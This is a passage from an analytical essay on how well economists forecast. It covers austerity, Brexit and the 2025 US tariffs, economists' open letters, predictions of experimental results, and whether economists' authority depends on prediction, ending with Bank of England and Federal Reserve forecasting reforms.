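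Forecasters probably underestimated the harm from austerity early in the crisis, though the multiplier of 1.6 is much less certain. The error mattered because governments were choosing how fast to cut. Blanchard and Leigh stress that this does not mean governments should have avoided cuts altogether, because the short-term loss of output is only one consideration.

### Brexit: the recession that did not come

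Before Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, economists predicted that a vote to leave would cause both an immediate economic shock and a slow, lasting loss. People often judge these predictions together, although they differed greatly in accuracy.

HM Treasury's *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016) predicted that a vote to leave would cause a recession, with GDP falling for four quarters. It also predicted that after two years, GDP would be 3.6 percent lower than after a vote to remain, and unemployment would be about 500,000 higher. In a "severe" scenario, GDP would be 6 percent lower. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the analysis and called its estimates reasonable.

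After Britain voted to leave, there was no recession and employment rose. The Treasury had assumed that interest rates would not change, but the Bank of England cut its rate by a quarter of a point that August and bought more bonds. That help was too small to explain an error of this size. The main mistake seems to have been expecting households and firms to stop spending as soon as they heard the result. According to NIESR's *Brexit forecasters* (2017), consumption in 2016 grew at its fastest pace since 2007, and people saved less to keep spending as prices rose. The Treasury's prediction that the pound would fall by 12 percent was fairly accurate, since it fell by about 10.

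The Treasury's prediction that GDP would be 3.6 percent lower after a vote to leave than after a vote to remain was less wrong than the prediction of a recession. Benjamin Born and colleagues later estimated that by 2018 the vote had reduced GDP by 1.7 to 2.5 percent, roughly half to two-thirds of the predicted loss.

Forecasts made just after the Brexit vote were even more accurate. Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?* (2018) describes a comparison by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute. Before the referendum, forecasters who assumed that Britain would stay in the EU expected, on average, growth of 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2018. Afterwards they cut this to 4.4 percent, and the economy grew by 4.9 percent. Their revised forecast for the three years was half a point too low. They had also expected growth to slow sharply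 in 2017 and rebound in 2018, but it slowed gradually instead.

A group called Economists for Brexit predicted that growth would speed up after a vote to leave, but growth slowed. NIESR, a British research institute, calls its own forecast and the OECD's relatively accurate. Although NIESR was assessing its own forecast, the figures support its conclusion.

### Brexit: the slow loss

The predictions of long-term loss have held up better, if later estimates are right. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Bloom, Bunn and colleagues estimate that by 2025 British GDP was 6 to 8 percent lower than it would have been without Brexit. The table compares this estimate with forecasts from 2016 and with NIESR estimates listed in Reuters' *Factbox-How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy*.

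| Source | Loss of GDP (percent) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Average of forecasts that the IMF collected in 2016 | About 4 | Long run |
| Treasury in 2016, assuming a trade deal like Canada's | 6.2 | After 15 years |
| Treasury in 2016, assuming no trade deal | 5.4 to 9.5 | After 15 years |
| Bloom and colleagues | 4 to 6 | By 2021 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 6 to 8 | By 2025 |
| NIESR, per person | 2 to 3 | By 2023 |
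| NIESR, per person | 5 to 6 | By 2035 |

The Treasury's figures come from an analysis the UK government published in April 2016, a month before it warned of a recession. The agreement Britain eventually reached was closest to the Canadian model.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were accurate over five years and too optimistic over ten. This is a little generous, because the 4 percent average was a forecast for the long run, not for 2021, and a loss that grows steadily to 8 percent must pass 4 percent at some point. It is fairer to say that most forecasters expected a substantial loss but, on this estimate, predicted too small a one. The researchers suggest that forecasters did not expect such long negotiations, which kept firms uncertain about what rules they would face.

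All of this depends on knowing how Britain would have done inside the European Union, which Bloom and colleagues estimate in two ways.

The first compares Britain with 33 other advanced economies. GDP per person grew at similar rates in Britain and the other countries between 2006 and 2016, so the researchers use the others' later growth as a guide to how Britain would otherwise have grown. They average the countries in five ways, for example by giving more weight to larger economies or to those that trade more with Britain. One is a synthetic control, in which an algorithm chooses the mixture of countries that best matches Britain before the vote. The United States makes up 61 percent of this mixture, Estonia 11 percent, Greece 10 percent and Italy 7 percent, with smaller shares for four other countries. The five methods give losses of between 6 and 10 percent, with an average of 8 percent.

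The second method compares British firms with one another. Suppose that growth fell from 3 percent to 1 at firms that dealt heavily with the European Union, and from 3 percent to 2 at firms that dealt with it very little. The extra fall of 1 point is then the estimated effect of greater exposure to Brexit. The researchers did this for about 7,000 firms with an equation of this form:

outcome = β × exposure to the EU × after the vote + firm's usual level + year's average + remainder

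Exposure is the average of six measures, including the shares of sales, supplies and workers that came from or went to the European Union. The researchers also allowed for how badly each firm said the pandemic had hit it. Adding up the effects on investment, employment and productivity gives a loss of 6 percent of GDP. The estimate assumes that Brexit did not affect firms with no exposure, so it may leave out harm to them, such as weaker demand from worried customers, and benefits, such as lower wages and interest rates.

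The best-known critic, the economist Julian Jessop, objects in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’* that the United States dominates the comparison, even though cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and the AI boom have made it grow unusually fast. Since 2016, GDP per person has grown slightly faster in Britain than in Germany and slightly slower than in France. Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) likewise notes that comparing Britain with those two countries, or with the average of the G7 group of large rich economies, shows no effect.

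Jessop is right that a good match before 2016 does not guarantee one afterwards, when the pandemic and the energy crisis hit countries differently. According to Think Scotland's *Three reasons why you should never trust a “doppelgänger”* (2026), the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, used a synthetic control and estimated losses from 4.3 to 10.4 percent by changing how the algorithm chose the comparison countries.

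But Germany is a doubtful benchmark too. It lost cheap Russian gas, and Brexit made it harder for German firms to sell to Britain. Anyone who picks Germany today also knows that it has grown slowly, whereas the algorithm used only data from before the vote. When Bloom and colleagues gave the most weight to large, nearby economies, which should partly meet Jessop's complaint, they still estimated a loss of 6 percent.

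Jessop also thinks that a loss of 8 percent fails a "smell test", because without it Britain would have outgrown every G7 country except the United States. The claim is less implausible when measured per person. GDP per person rose by about 4 percent between the referendum and early 2025. If that left it 8 percent below its potential, it would otherwise have risen by 13 percent (1.04 ÷ 0.92 = 1.13), or 1.4 percent a year. That is modest by Britain's historical standards but faster than its large neighbours grew.

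His objection to the comparison of firms is harder to answer. Firms that sold a lot to Europe may have struggled because European economies were weak, which would look the same in the data as damage from Brexit. A loss of several percent is more likely than none, because two quite different methods both produce that result, but the evidence does not settle whether the loss is nearer 3 percent or 8.

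### Did economists get Trump's tariffs wrong?

In 2025 President Trump raised American tariffs to their highest level in decades. That December, two reviews of economists' forecasts for the year came to opposite conclusions. Gascon (2025), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, called the forecasts "rather accurate" in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*. Stephen Moore, a former adviser to Trump, wrote in *The Economists Got 2025 All Wrong* (Moore, 2025) that economists had wrongly predicted high inflation and low growth because they hated Trump.

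Both were judging much the same forecast. The Blue Chip consensus in December 2024 was 2.1 percent growth in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024). Moore compared this full-year forecast with growth in single quarters. A week before his article, statisticians had reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, after strong growth in the second.

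*Still Crazy After All These Years*, published by the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, which Moore co-founded, compared the 2.1 percent forecast with growth of "closer to 4%" over three quarters. Only two of those quarters had been that strong. Later figures in Fox Business' *US economic growth revised lower in fourth quarter* put growth in the first three quarters at −0.6, 3.8 and 4.4 percent, an average of 2.5 percent.

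Growth was then weak in the fourth quarter. Statisticians first estimated it at 1.4 percent, then cut the estimate to 0.7 and later to 0.5. Quartz (2026) reports that a government shutdown took about 1 percentage point off growth. Growth for the whole year was 2.1 percent, as the Blue Chip panel had forecast.

The date of the forecast matters even more than the choice of quarters. The table adds two *Wall Street Journal* surveys of economists, one from January 2025 and one from April, just after Trump announced the largest tariffs. All figures are percentages, and these surveys measure growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

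| Forecast | Forecast value | Compared with | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, Blue Chip, December 2024 | 2.1 | Whole year | 2.1 |
| The same | 2.1 | Second and third quarters only | 4.1 |
| Growth, *Journal*, January | 2.0 | Fourth quarter on fourth quarter | 2.0 |
| Growth, *Journal*, April | 0.8 | Fourth quarter on fourth quarter | 2.0 |
| Inflation, *Journal*, January | 2.7 | Year to December | 2.7 |
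| Inflation, *Journal*, April | 3.6 | Year to December | 2.7 |

The forecasts from before the tariffs were very accurate, and those from April were much too pessimistic. Moore's complaint that economists expected inflation above 3 percent is true of the April survey, but not of the forecasts of "this time last year" that he says he is judging. The growth figures are those published by April 2026. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled a revision of every quarter since early 2021 for September 2026, so the exact match may not last.

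Moore's explanation for the errors also fits the record poorly. In December 2023, under President Biden, the Blue Chip panel forecast 1.3 percent growth for 2024, and the St. Louis Fed put the likely result at about 2.7 percent. Forecasters had underestimated growth by more under a Democrat. Moore may still be right that their 1.9 percent forecast for 2026 was too low, since the revised figure for growth in the first half of that year is 2.4 percent.

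None of these comparisons tests whether economists understand tariffs. The accurate forecasts were made before the tariffs and could not have accounted for their actual size. The pessimistic forecasts from April assumed tariffs that Trump suspended or reduced within weeks. Nobody can tell from total growth how much the remaining tariffs slowed the economy, partly because the AI investment boom was raising growth at the same time.

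Prices offer a more direct test. Alberto Cavallo and colleagues tracked the prices of individual goods at large American retailers and estimated that tariffs had raised consumer prices by about 0.7 percent by the autumn of 2025. If so, inflation of 2.7 percent would have been about 2 percent without them. In that case, economists were right that tariffs would raise prices, but those who expected a surge were wrong. Moore accepts that tariffs made aluminium, coffee and beef more expensive, but argues that deregulation and tax cuts offset the effect on overall prices. This is also a claim about what prices would have been under different policies, and he gives no estimate to support it.

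### Letters signed by many economists

When hundreds of economists sign a letter, readers may take it as the profession's view. Three such letters are famous for being wrong.

In March 1981, 364 British university economists published a statement against Margaret Thatcher's economic policies, soon after her government's budget raised taxes during a recession. In November 2010, about two dozen economists, investors and commentators wrote to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to oppose the Fed's plan to buy $600 billion of government bonds. Shortly before Argentina elected Javier Milei president in November 2023, more than 100 economists, including Thomas Piketty, warned against his programme, which included deep spending cuts and replacing the peso with the dollar.

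| Letter | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | The policies will "deepen the depression" | Output began to recover within months, but unemployment rose for years and passed 3 million | Wrong on output, right on jobs |
| 1981 | They will "erode the industrial base" | Manufacturing output stayed below its 1979 level until the late 1980s | Largely right |
| 1981 | They will not bring inflation "permanently under control" | Inflation fell from 18 percent in 1980 to about 5 in 1983, but was close to 10 in 1990 | Partly right |
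| 2010 | Bond-buying will "risk currency debasement and inflation" | Inflation averaged less than 2 percent over the next four years | Too vague to refute, but a poor warning |
| 2010 | It will not promote employment | Unemployment fell from 9.8 to 5.8 percent in four years | Probably wrong |
| 2023 | Large spending cuts "would increase already high levels of poverty" | The poverty rate rose from 42 to 53 percent in early 2024, then fell to 32 percent by mid-2025 | Right at first, then wrong |
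| 2023 | The programme is likely to cause "more devastation" in the short run | GDP fell by less than 2 percent in 2024 and grew in 2025, while monthly inflation fell from 25 percent to below 3 | Exaggerated |

The 1981 letter deserves a better reputation than it has. Its critics point out that the economy began to grow almost as soon as the letter appeared. But the signatories also claimed that other policies would have worked better, and a slow recovery does not refute that. Stephen Nickell, who signed the letter and later helped set British interest rates, has argued that it was right because unemployment stayed very high for years. However, the budget allowed the government to cut interest rates, which may have helped the recovery that the signatories failed to foresee.

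When Bloomberg contacted signatories of the 2010 letter four years later, several defended it by saying they had warned only of a risk and had given no date. A warning without a date cannot be proved wrong, but the inflation that began in 2021 does not vindicate the letter, because that inflation came more than a decade later, after a pandemic and much larger bond purchases.

The letter on Milei is the hardest to score. He did not replace the peso with the dollar, so that part of the warning remains untested. Poverty jumped partly because he devalued the peso by about half in his first days in office, and another president might have had to do something similar. The signatories also predicted long-run damage. Argentina needed large loans from the IMF and help from the American Treasury in 2025, so it is too early to dismiss that prediction.

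These letters are a biased sample, because people remember the embarrassing ones. They also differ from ordinary economic advice, since a letter that hundreds of people will sign tends to contain strong adjectives and no numbers. The signatories agree on opposing a policy more than they agree on an estimate of its effects. A large number of names adds little evidence, because the signatories' judgments are not independent.

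### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments provide the missing comparison, because researchers can randomly give a policy to some people and not to others. Researchers can also ask economists to predict the result.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how well academics could predict the effects of different ways of motivating people to do a deliberately dull task. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. The researchers randomly divided them into 18 groups and gave each group a different reason to try hard, such as a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 points they scored, or a comparison with how others had done. They then told 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the results for three groups and asked them to predict the results for the other 15.

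The academics' average prediction correlated well with the actual results (0.77) and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual predictions. Averaging just five people's predictions improved accuracy a lot. Academics who were more senior, were more often cited, or had researched the kind of incentive in question were no more accurate than others.

DellaVigna and Pope found that academics' predictions had smaller errors than those of undergraduates, business students and online workers, but that all four groups were about equally good at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. When the researchers averaged each group's predictions, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

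Lay people tended to misjudge how many points people would score under each incentive, but still ranked the incentives well. For example, if two incentives lead people to score 1,900 and 2,000 points, someone who predicts 1,400 and 1,500 is wrong by 500 points each time but ranks them perfectly. A minister choosing between two letters to taxpayers needs only the ranking, and could do as well by asking a crowd of taxpayers as by asking academics. But to decide whether either letter is worth the postage, the minister needs the size of the effect, which the academics predicted better.

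A single experiment about pressing keys is a narrow test. DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt have since analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions before researchers know their results. The platform had received more than 53,000 predictions, and results were available for 66 of the projects. The average prediction was again informative, but people tended to expect larger effects than the studies found. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, specialists in the field were no more accurate than other academics, and people who felt more confident were less accurate.

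Economists are also imperfect at predicting how well a result will hold in other settings. In a follow-up that Chicago Booth describes, DellaVigna and Pope varied the participants and the task. The results differed little between kinds of people, and less than a panel of experts had expected.

However, policies often have smaller effects when governments adopt them than they had in published studies. DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic experiments on "nudges", such as reminder letters, with 126 trials that two organisations ran for American governments. The academic nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government ones by 1.4. Much of the gap arises because journals are more likely to publish striking results, so an economist who relies on published studies will predict effects that are too large.

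National policies raise a further difficulty because they affect everyone at once. Suppose an experiment offers coaching to 100 of a town's 1,000 jobseekers, and 10 more of them find work as a result. If they took jobs that 10 other applicants would have got, coaching all 1,000 would create no jobs. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in France by varying the share of young jobseekers who received help from one area to another. They found that those who got help gained partly at the expense of those who did not.

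Skill at predicting the results of experiments is therefore most relevant to policies that resemble them, such as changing the wording of a letter or the size of a small subsidy. It is little guide to how well economists can predict the effects of a country leaving a trading bloc, where they have no earlier case to learn from and the outcome depends on years of negotiation. For policies in between, governments could build up a record by asking for numerical predictions before each programme starts. Davies writes in *Predict science to improve science* that he has for years urged clients to do this when he evaluates their programmes, but cannot recall ever persuading one.

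## Does economists' authority depend on prediction?

When critics bring up missed recessions, economists often reply that forecasting is not really their job. If they are right, those misses should reduce their authority only a little. But then some other skill has to justify the public's trust, and outsiders need a way to check that economists have that skill.

### The case for judging economists by their predictions

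Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" argued that unrealistic assumptions do not count against a theory if its predictions are good. He gave the example of predicting an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player works out complicated geometry. No player does, but the predictions succeed. His essay suggests this argument about authority:

1. Advice about a policy always depends on a prediction of what the policy would do.
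2. A theory earns trust by correctly predicting facts that nobody used to build it.
3. Economists therefore have authority to advise on a policy only if the theories behind their advice have predicted such facts well.

Friedman was writing about how to test theories, so the conclusion goes further than he did. His "predictions" could also concern the past. If a theory implies that wages fell in a mining town in the 1890s, wage records that a historian finds later can test it. A forecast of next year's GDP tests a theory much less cleanly, because GDP also depends on wars and oil prices. Friedman's argument therefore makes economists' predictions about policies more important than their recession forecasts. Predictive success also doesn't prove that a model is right. In Hendry and Mizon's simulations, a badly wrong model produced good forecasts as long as the long-run average stayed the same.

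The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg made a harsher argument in *Economics: Mathematical Politics or Science of Diminishing Returns?* (1992):

1. An empirical science on the right track gets better at predicting over time.
2. Economics has had a very long time and has hardly improved.
3. Economics is therefore not on the right track, and economists cannot claim the authority of an empirical science.

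Rosenberg blames economists' weak predictions on their practice of explaining choices by people's beliefs and preferences, which nobody can measure separately from the choices themselves. If a shopper unexpectedly buys the more expensive brand, an economist can say that the shopper must have preferred it. This explanation protects the theory but does not help predict the next purchase. Rosenberg accepts that economists can make "generic" predictions, such as that a price cap will cause a shortage, but complains that they have not progressed to predicting its size.

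Meteorologists have made the kind of progress Rosenberg wants. Their five-day forecasts are now about as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. Economists have made little progress in forecasting growth and inflation beyond the current quarter, so he is largely right about those forecasts. He is less convincing about economics as a whole, because economists now have far better evidence than they had in the 1950s on questions such as how minimum wages affect employment.

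Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laypeople usually cannot judge the technical arguments between experts.
2. They can often check whether an expert's earlier claims came true. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse, but on that date anyone can look at the sky.
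3. A track record is therefore among the best evidence a layperson has for choosing between experts.

Laypeople can also judge experts by their credentials, how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them and whether they have something to gain. In economics, these are poor substitutes for a forecasting record. The forecasters who missed the 2008 crisis had excellent credentials, and agreement among economists adds little evidence when they use the same data and make the same mistakes.

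Goldman's argument is the most persuasive because he claims the least. People can use it to choose between experts without concluding that an expert with no record deserves no trust. A track record also doesn't have to consist of forecasts. Someone who repairs air conditioners may never make a public prediction, but customers can tell whether the machine works afterwards.

### Seismologists and doctors

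After the 2008 crisis, Spaventa compared economists with seismologists, who have authority even though they cannot predict when earthquakes will happen. In 1985, American government scientists gave a 95 percent chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, by 1993, but it came in 2004. Governments still rely on seismologists, which suggests that failing to predict when a crisis will happen should not disqualify economists.

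But seismologists make other predictions that anyone with a list of earthquakes can check by counting. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. A region that has 100 earthquakes of at least magnitude 4 in a decade should have about 10 of at least magnitude 5 and one of at least magnitude 6.

Doctors cannot say when a patient will have a heart attack, but they can estimate the risk. If they estimate that each of 1,000 patients has a 10 percent chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, about 100 should have one. Researchers who checked an American risk calculator introduced in 2013 in this way found that it overestimated the risk for several groups of patients. Doctors also have randomised trials to show that their treatments work.

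The comparison with seismology therefore shows that experts can earn authority without predicting dates, but not that they can earn it without any checkable record. The closest thing economists have to such a record is research on credit booms, which estimates the chance of a financial crisis within three years. This research has far fewer events to learn from, because most countries go decades between banking crises, while California has thousands of small earthquakes a year.

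Experts who cannot predict a disaster also cannot rule one out. In 2009, days before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official told residents that recent tremors posed no danger. A court later convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter, but an appeal court acquitted the scientists. Many residents were angry about the reassurance rather than the failure to predict the date. Comparing economists with seismologists therefore does not excuse those who said in 2007 that the damage from subprime lending would be contained, because they made a similar mistake.

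### Explaining causes and measuring effects

Economists may also deserve authority because they understand how markets work, even if they cannot forecast economy-wide totals. For example, in George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and lowers offers further. The model explains why a market might shrink, but it does not predict that any particular market will.

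Outsiders find it hard to tell a true explanation from one that merely sounds right. In *Prediction versus accommodation in economics* (2019), the philosopher Robert Northcott distinguishes predicting new facts from "accommodating" facts already known. Accommodation can be enough if we have independent reasons to trust the theory behind an explanation. Someone who already trusts standard economic theory may therefore be satisfied with a model that fits the past. Northcott argues that people without that trust should often demand predictions.

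This is a serious problem for economists who want authority based on explanation alone, because the public is asking whether to trust their theories. Northcott and Anna Alexandrova have also argued that a model can give economists a feeling of understanding without explaining anything. Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. When the recession expected in the United States in 2023 didn't happen, several explanations fit the facts, and a layperson has no good way to choose between them.

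Economists can make their understanding easier to check by using it to build something. In 1990, New Zealand's government followed consultants' advice to auction radio frequencies to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid. Because there were few bidders, some winners paid far less than they had bid, and even people with no training in economics could see that something had gone wrong. One firm bid 100,000 New Zealand dollars and paid 6, and another bid 7 million and paid 5,000.

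In 1994, economists designed a different kind of auction for the United States, in which bidders competed for many licences at once over many rounds. It raised billions of dollars, and other countries copied it. Alexandrova and Northcott argue that theory alone could not have produced the design, and that laboratory tests were essential for finding faults. Even so, economists showed a practical skill that did not involve forecasting the economy, and outsiders could see the result. It is harder to establish how much another design would have raised.

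Measuring causal effects is a third skill that economists can offer instead of forecasting, and other researchers can check it by repeating the studies. In a 2016 paper, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction in 11 of them, and the effects averaged about two-thirds of their original size. A layperson can use this track record to adjust new results. If a new experiment reports that a bonus raises effort by 9 percent, 6 percent is a better guess.

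Using a measured effect to set policy still requires prediction. A government that adopts a job-training scheme because it worked in one city is predicting that it will work in others. Economists often overestimate the effects of policies when they rely on published studies, so they have more authority to measure a policy's effect than to say what will happen when a government copies it.

### Why aren't economists rich?

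Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, argued in *If You're So Smart* (1990) that economics itself implies that economists cannot sell reliably profitable forecasts to the public. Someone who knew where interest rates were heading could make a fortune by trading before anyone else did. Publishing the forecast would let others trade on it too, until no profit remained. An economist who sells predictions of next year's interest rates therefore deserves the same suspicion as a racing tipster.

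This is a good defence of some forecasting failures. The Bank of England assumed in 2021 that gas prices would follow the path implied by financial markets, and was badly wrong. But if its economists could reliably have predicted gas prices better than the market did, they could have made a lot of money trading on their predictions.

The argument explains much less about recessions, because trading on a forecast can remove the profit without making the forecast false. Suppose shares in a building company cost $100, and an economist correctly predicts a recession that will cut their value to $80. If investors believe the forecast, the price will fall to about $80 immediately. Nobody can then profit from the news, but the recession may still come. The slope of the yield curve, for example, is freely available, yet it continued to predict recessions several quarters ahead better than professional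 forecasters did.

McCloskey's argument is also not a reason to grant economists authority, because not being rich doesn't distinguish them from astrologers. An economist who cannot sell profitable forecasts still has to show some other ability that the public can check.

### Can policy be good when forecasts are bad?

The Bank of England argues that people should judge its interest rate committee by whether it meets the inflation target, and that forecasts are only a means to that end. This standard is convenient for the Bank, but it is also demanding, because the committee fails it if inflation is 10 percent when the target is 2, even if it forecast inflation accurately.

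A committee can set good policy after a bad forecast if it notices the mistake quickly and responds well. In an invented example, two committees with a 2 percent inflation target face the same jump in energy prices. Changes in interest rates act too slowly to affect inflation in the first year.

| | Forecast for year 1 | Inflation in year 1 | Inflation in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the shock, then raises interest rates promptly | 2 | 8 | 2 |
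| Foresees the shock but leaves interest rates alone | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The second committee would win a forecasting contest, although the first set better policy. Their performance against the inflation target does not differ until the third year, so it is unfair to judge a central bank on inflation in the months just after a shock.

Bernanke adds that even inaccurate forecasts can make policy more coherent and predictable if policymakers build them consistently from the best available information. A committee also learns from its errors. If its forecasts keep missing in the same direction, it should suspect that its model of the economy is wrong.

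Bad forecasts can still cause bad policy by delaying action. The Federal Reserve's belief that inflation was transitory helped delay its first interest rate rise until inflation was above 6 percent. Because interest rates take time to affect the economy, the committees that set them have to do some forecasting and cannot just react to the latest figures.

British law and practice make it fairly easy for the public to compare inflation with the target. When inflation is more than 1 percentage point from the target, the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to explain why. The Bank gained control of interest rates in 1997, and its governor did not have to write a letter until 2007. But inflation was low and stable in most rich countries during that decade, including some whose central banks worked quite differently. The Bank's apparent success may therefore have been luck, as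 a run of good forecasts can be.

Votes provide some further evidence. Each of the nine members of the British committee has to defend their own vote, and Parliament can call them to testify. In November 2021 two of them voted to raise rates, a month before the majority did. Outsiders can therefore see who wanted to act sooner, though they can't infer much about skill from a month's difference.

The Fed's results are harder to judge because Congress gave it two goals. It has done well on employment (in September 2026 its chairman, Warsh, put unemployment at about 4.1 percent) but has missed its inflation target for years. The public cannot tell from this record alone whether a better committee could have achieved both goals.

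A central bank with mediocre forecasts may still deserve its power over interest rates if the realistic alternative, control by elected politicians, is worse. Politicians have a reason to cut rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation from 1955 to 1988, without slower growth. The correlation does not prove that independence lowered inflation, because voters who hate inflation may choose both an independent central bank and low inflation. In Turkey, the president pressed the central bank to cut rates as inflation rose in 2021, and official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022.

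### How the Bank of England changed what it claims

Central banks have begun to claim less for their forecasts. The Bank of England's *Response* to Bernanke's review commits the Bank to acting on all 12 of its recommendations. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Problem Bernanke found | Recommendation | Change so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated software and serious weaknesses in the main model, COMPASS | Modernise the software, and replace or thoroughly revise COMPASS | Staff improved the model's treatment of energy |
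| Staff make small changes to the previous forecast and patch over problems with judgement | Highlight large errors and investigate their causes | The Bank published a detailed evaluation in January 2026 and plans more |
| The central forecast gets too much attention | Publish alternative scenarios and play down the central forecast | The Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast in April 2026 |

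He also recommended that the Bank's models allow high prices to push up wages, and that they stop assuming people will always expect low inflation in the long run. These changes address weaknesses exposed by the inflation of 2021 to 2023. He left for later the large question of whether the committee should publish its own forecast of interest rates instead of using the path that markets expect.

The Bank used to describe its published forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement". Bernanke pointed out that nobody had defined this phrase. The Bank now describes its forecasts as projections that are based on a staff proposal and that a majority of the committee considers reasonable baselines. The new description is a more honest account of how nine people with different views produce a single set of numbers. It is a weaker claim, though, because a baseline can be reasonable even if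 no member thinks it is the most likely outcome.

Some outside economists wanted a clearer division of responsibility. In King's College London's collection of responses, *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, Jack Meaning of Barclays proposed making the Bank's staff responsible for the "best collective judgement". Outsiders could then assess the staff on their forecasts and the Monetary Policy Committee on its decisions, without having to guess whose opinion a forecast represented.

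Lombardelli, the deputy governor responsible for monetary policy, promised in *Managing the present, shaping the future* to make scenarios, or "different stories about the economy", more central to policymaking. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) stress in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that no single form of analysis leads mechanically to a decision.

The war with Iran soon tested this approach. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the committee voted 8–1 in April to keep its interest rate at 3.75 percent, and the dissenting member wanted an increase. Reuters (2026) reported that in the least inflationary of the Bank's three scenarios, energy prices followed the path implied by markets, weak spending prevented a further round of wage and price rises, and inflation peaked at just over 3.5 percent at the end of 2026.

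Scenarios help people understand how a committee might respond to different events, but they are especially hard to score if the Bank attaches no probabilities to them, because nobody can then show that it gave too much weight to the wrong one.

This problem also affects Bernanke's advice to abolish fan charts, which surround a forecast with shaded bands that widen further into the future. He says they have weak conceptual foundations and the public pays little attention to them. But the bands represent probabilities, so researchers can check whether outcomes fall inside them as often as those probabilities imply. Bernanke suggests publishing the Bank's past errors instead, which would show readers how accurate its forecasts have been but not how uncertain the committee is about the current one.

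In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, Pill, the Bank's chief economist, calls the reforms a "wicked problem", meaning one that nobody completely solves. He is probably right that forecasting methods will always need improvement. But a reform with no end point needs interim tests, or outsiders cannot tell whether it is working.

### The Federal Reserve stops giving guidance

Kevin Warsh became the Fed's chairman in May 2026 and quickly dropped forward guidance, a central bank's statements about where it is likely to set interest rates. The Fed had used it regularly since December 2008. In June, Warsh explained that the new policy statement was shorter and gave no such guidance (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). He also declined to submit his own economic projections, though he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs, and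 he appointed a task force to review the Fed's communications.

Markets still had clues from the projections that 18 of Warsh's colleagues submitted that June. Half of the 18 thought the interest rate should be higher by the end of the year, and the median projection was 3.8 percent. In September the committee raised its target range to between 3.75 and 4 percent. The projections that Warsh found unhelpful have been a good guide so far, though this is only one case.

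### Should central banks publish fewer forecasts?

*In Our Time* (Warsh 2026) argues against forward guidance in normal times, partly because policymakers who announce their plans find it harder to change them. In September 2020, for example, the Fed said it expected to keep interest rates near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2 percent for some time. Warsh cites Christina and David Romer, who concluded from the inflation of 2021 that guidance "can be a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions".

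Steil and Schuster argue that officials have an incentive to vote for the interest rates they projected, even after newer data have discredited those projections. Mahedy, who watched the Fed's process for years, agrees in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (2026) that published forecasts had begun to constrain its policymakers. But he criticises how Warsh made the change, because most of the committee regards transparency as the foundation of monetary policy.

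Warsh also argues that guidance creates a "hall of mirrors", in which investors follow the Fed while the Fed looks to market prices for information. Suppose investors' own information suggests that interest rates will have to reach 5 percent, but the Fed has signalled 4. If investors give the Fed's signal 80 percent of the weight, market prices will imply a rate of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 percent. Policymakers may then think that investors nearly agree with them, even though the 4.2 percent mostly reflects the Fed's own signal.

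There is some evidence for this. Warsh cites research by Eric Engstrom suggesting that surveys and markets are too slow to move away from the Fed's old projections, which leads to predictable errors. He also cites a 2002 model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which public information can do harm because people rely on it too heavily. But Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports transparency, because publishing information makes people better off if it is at least as accurate as what they know privately.

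The strongest reason to publish forecasts is that they show the public what policymakers were thinking before anyone knew the result. Bernanke argues that forecasts require a central bank to explain its view of the economy, why that view has changed, and what it has learned from its errors. Without them, a committee surprised by 5 percent inflation could later claim to have seen the risk all along.

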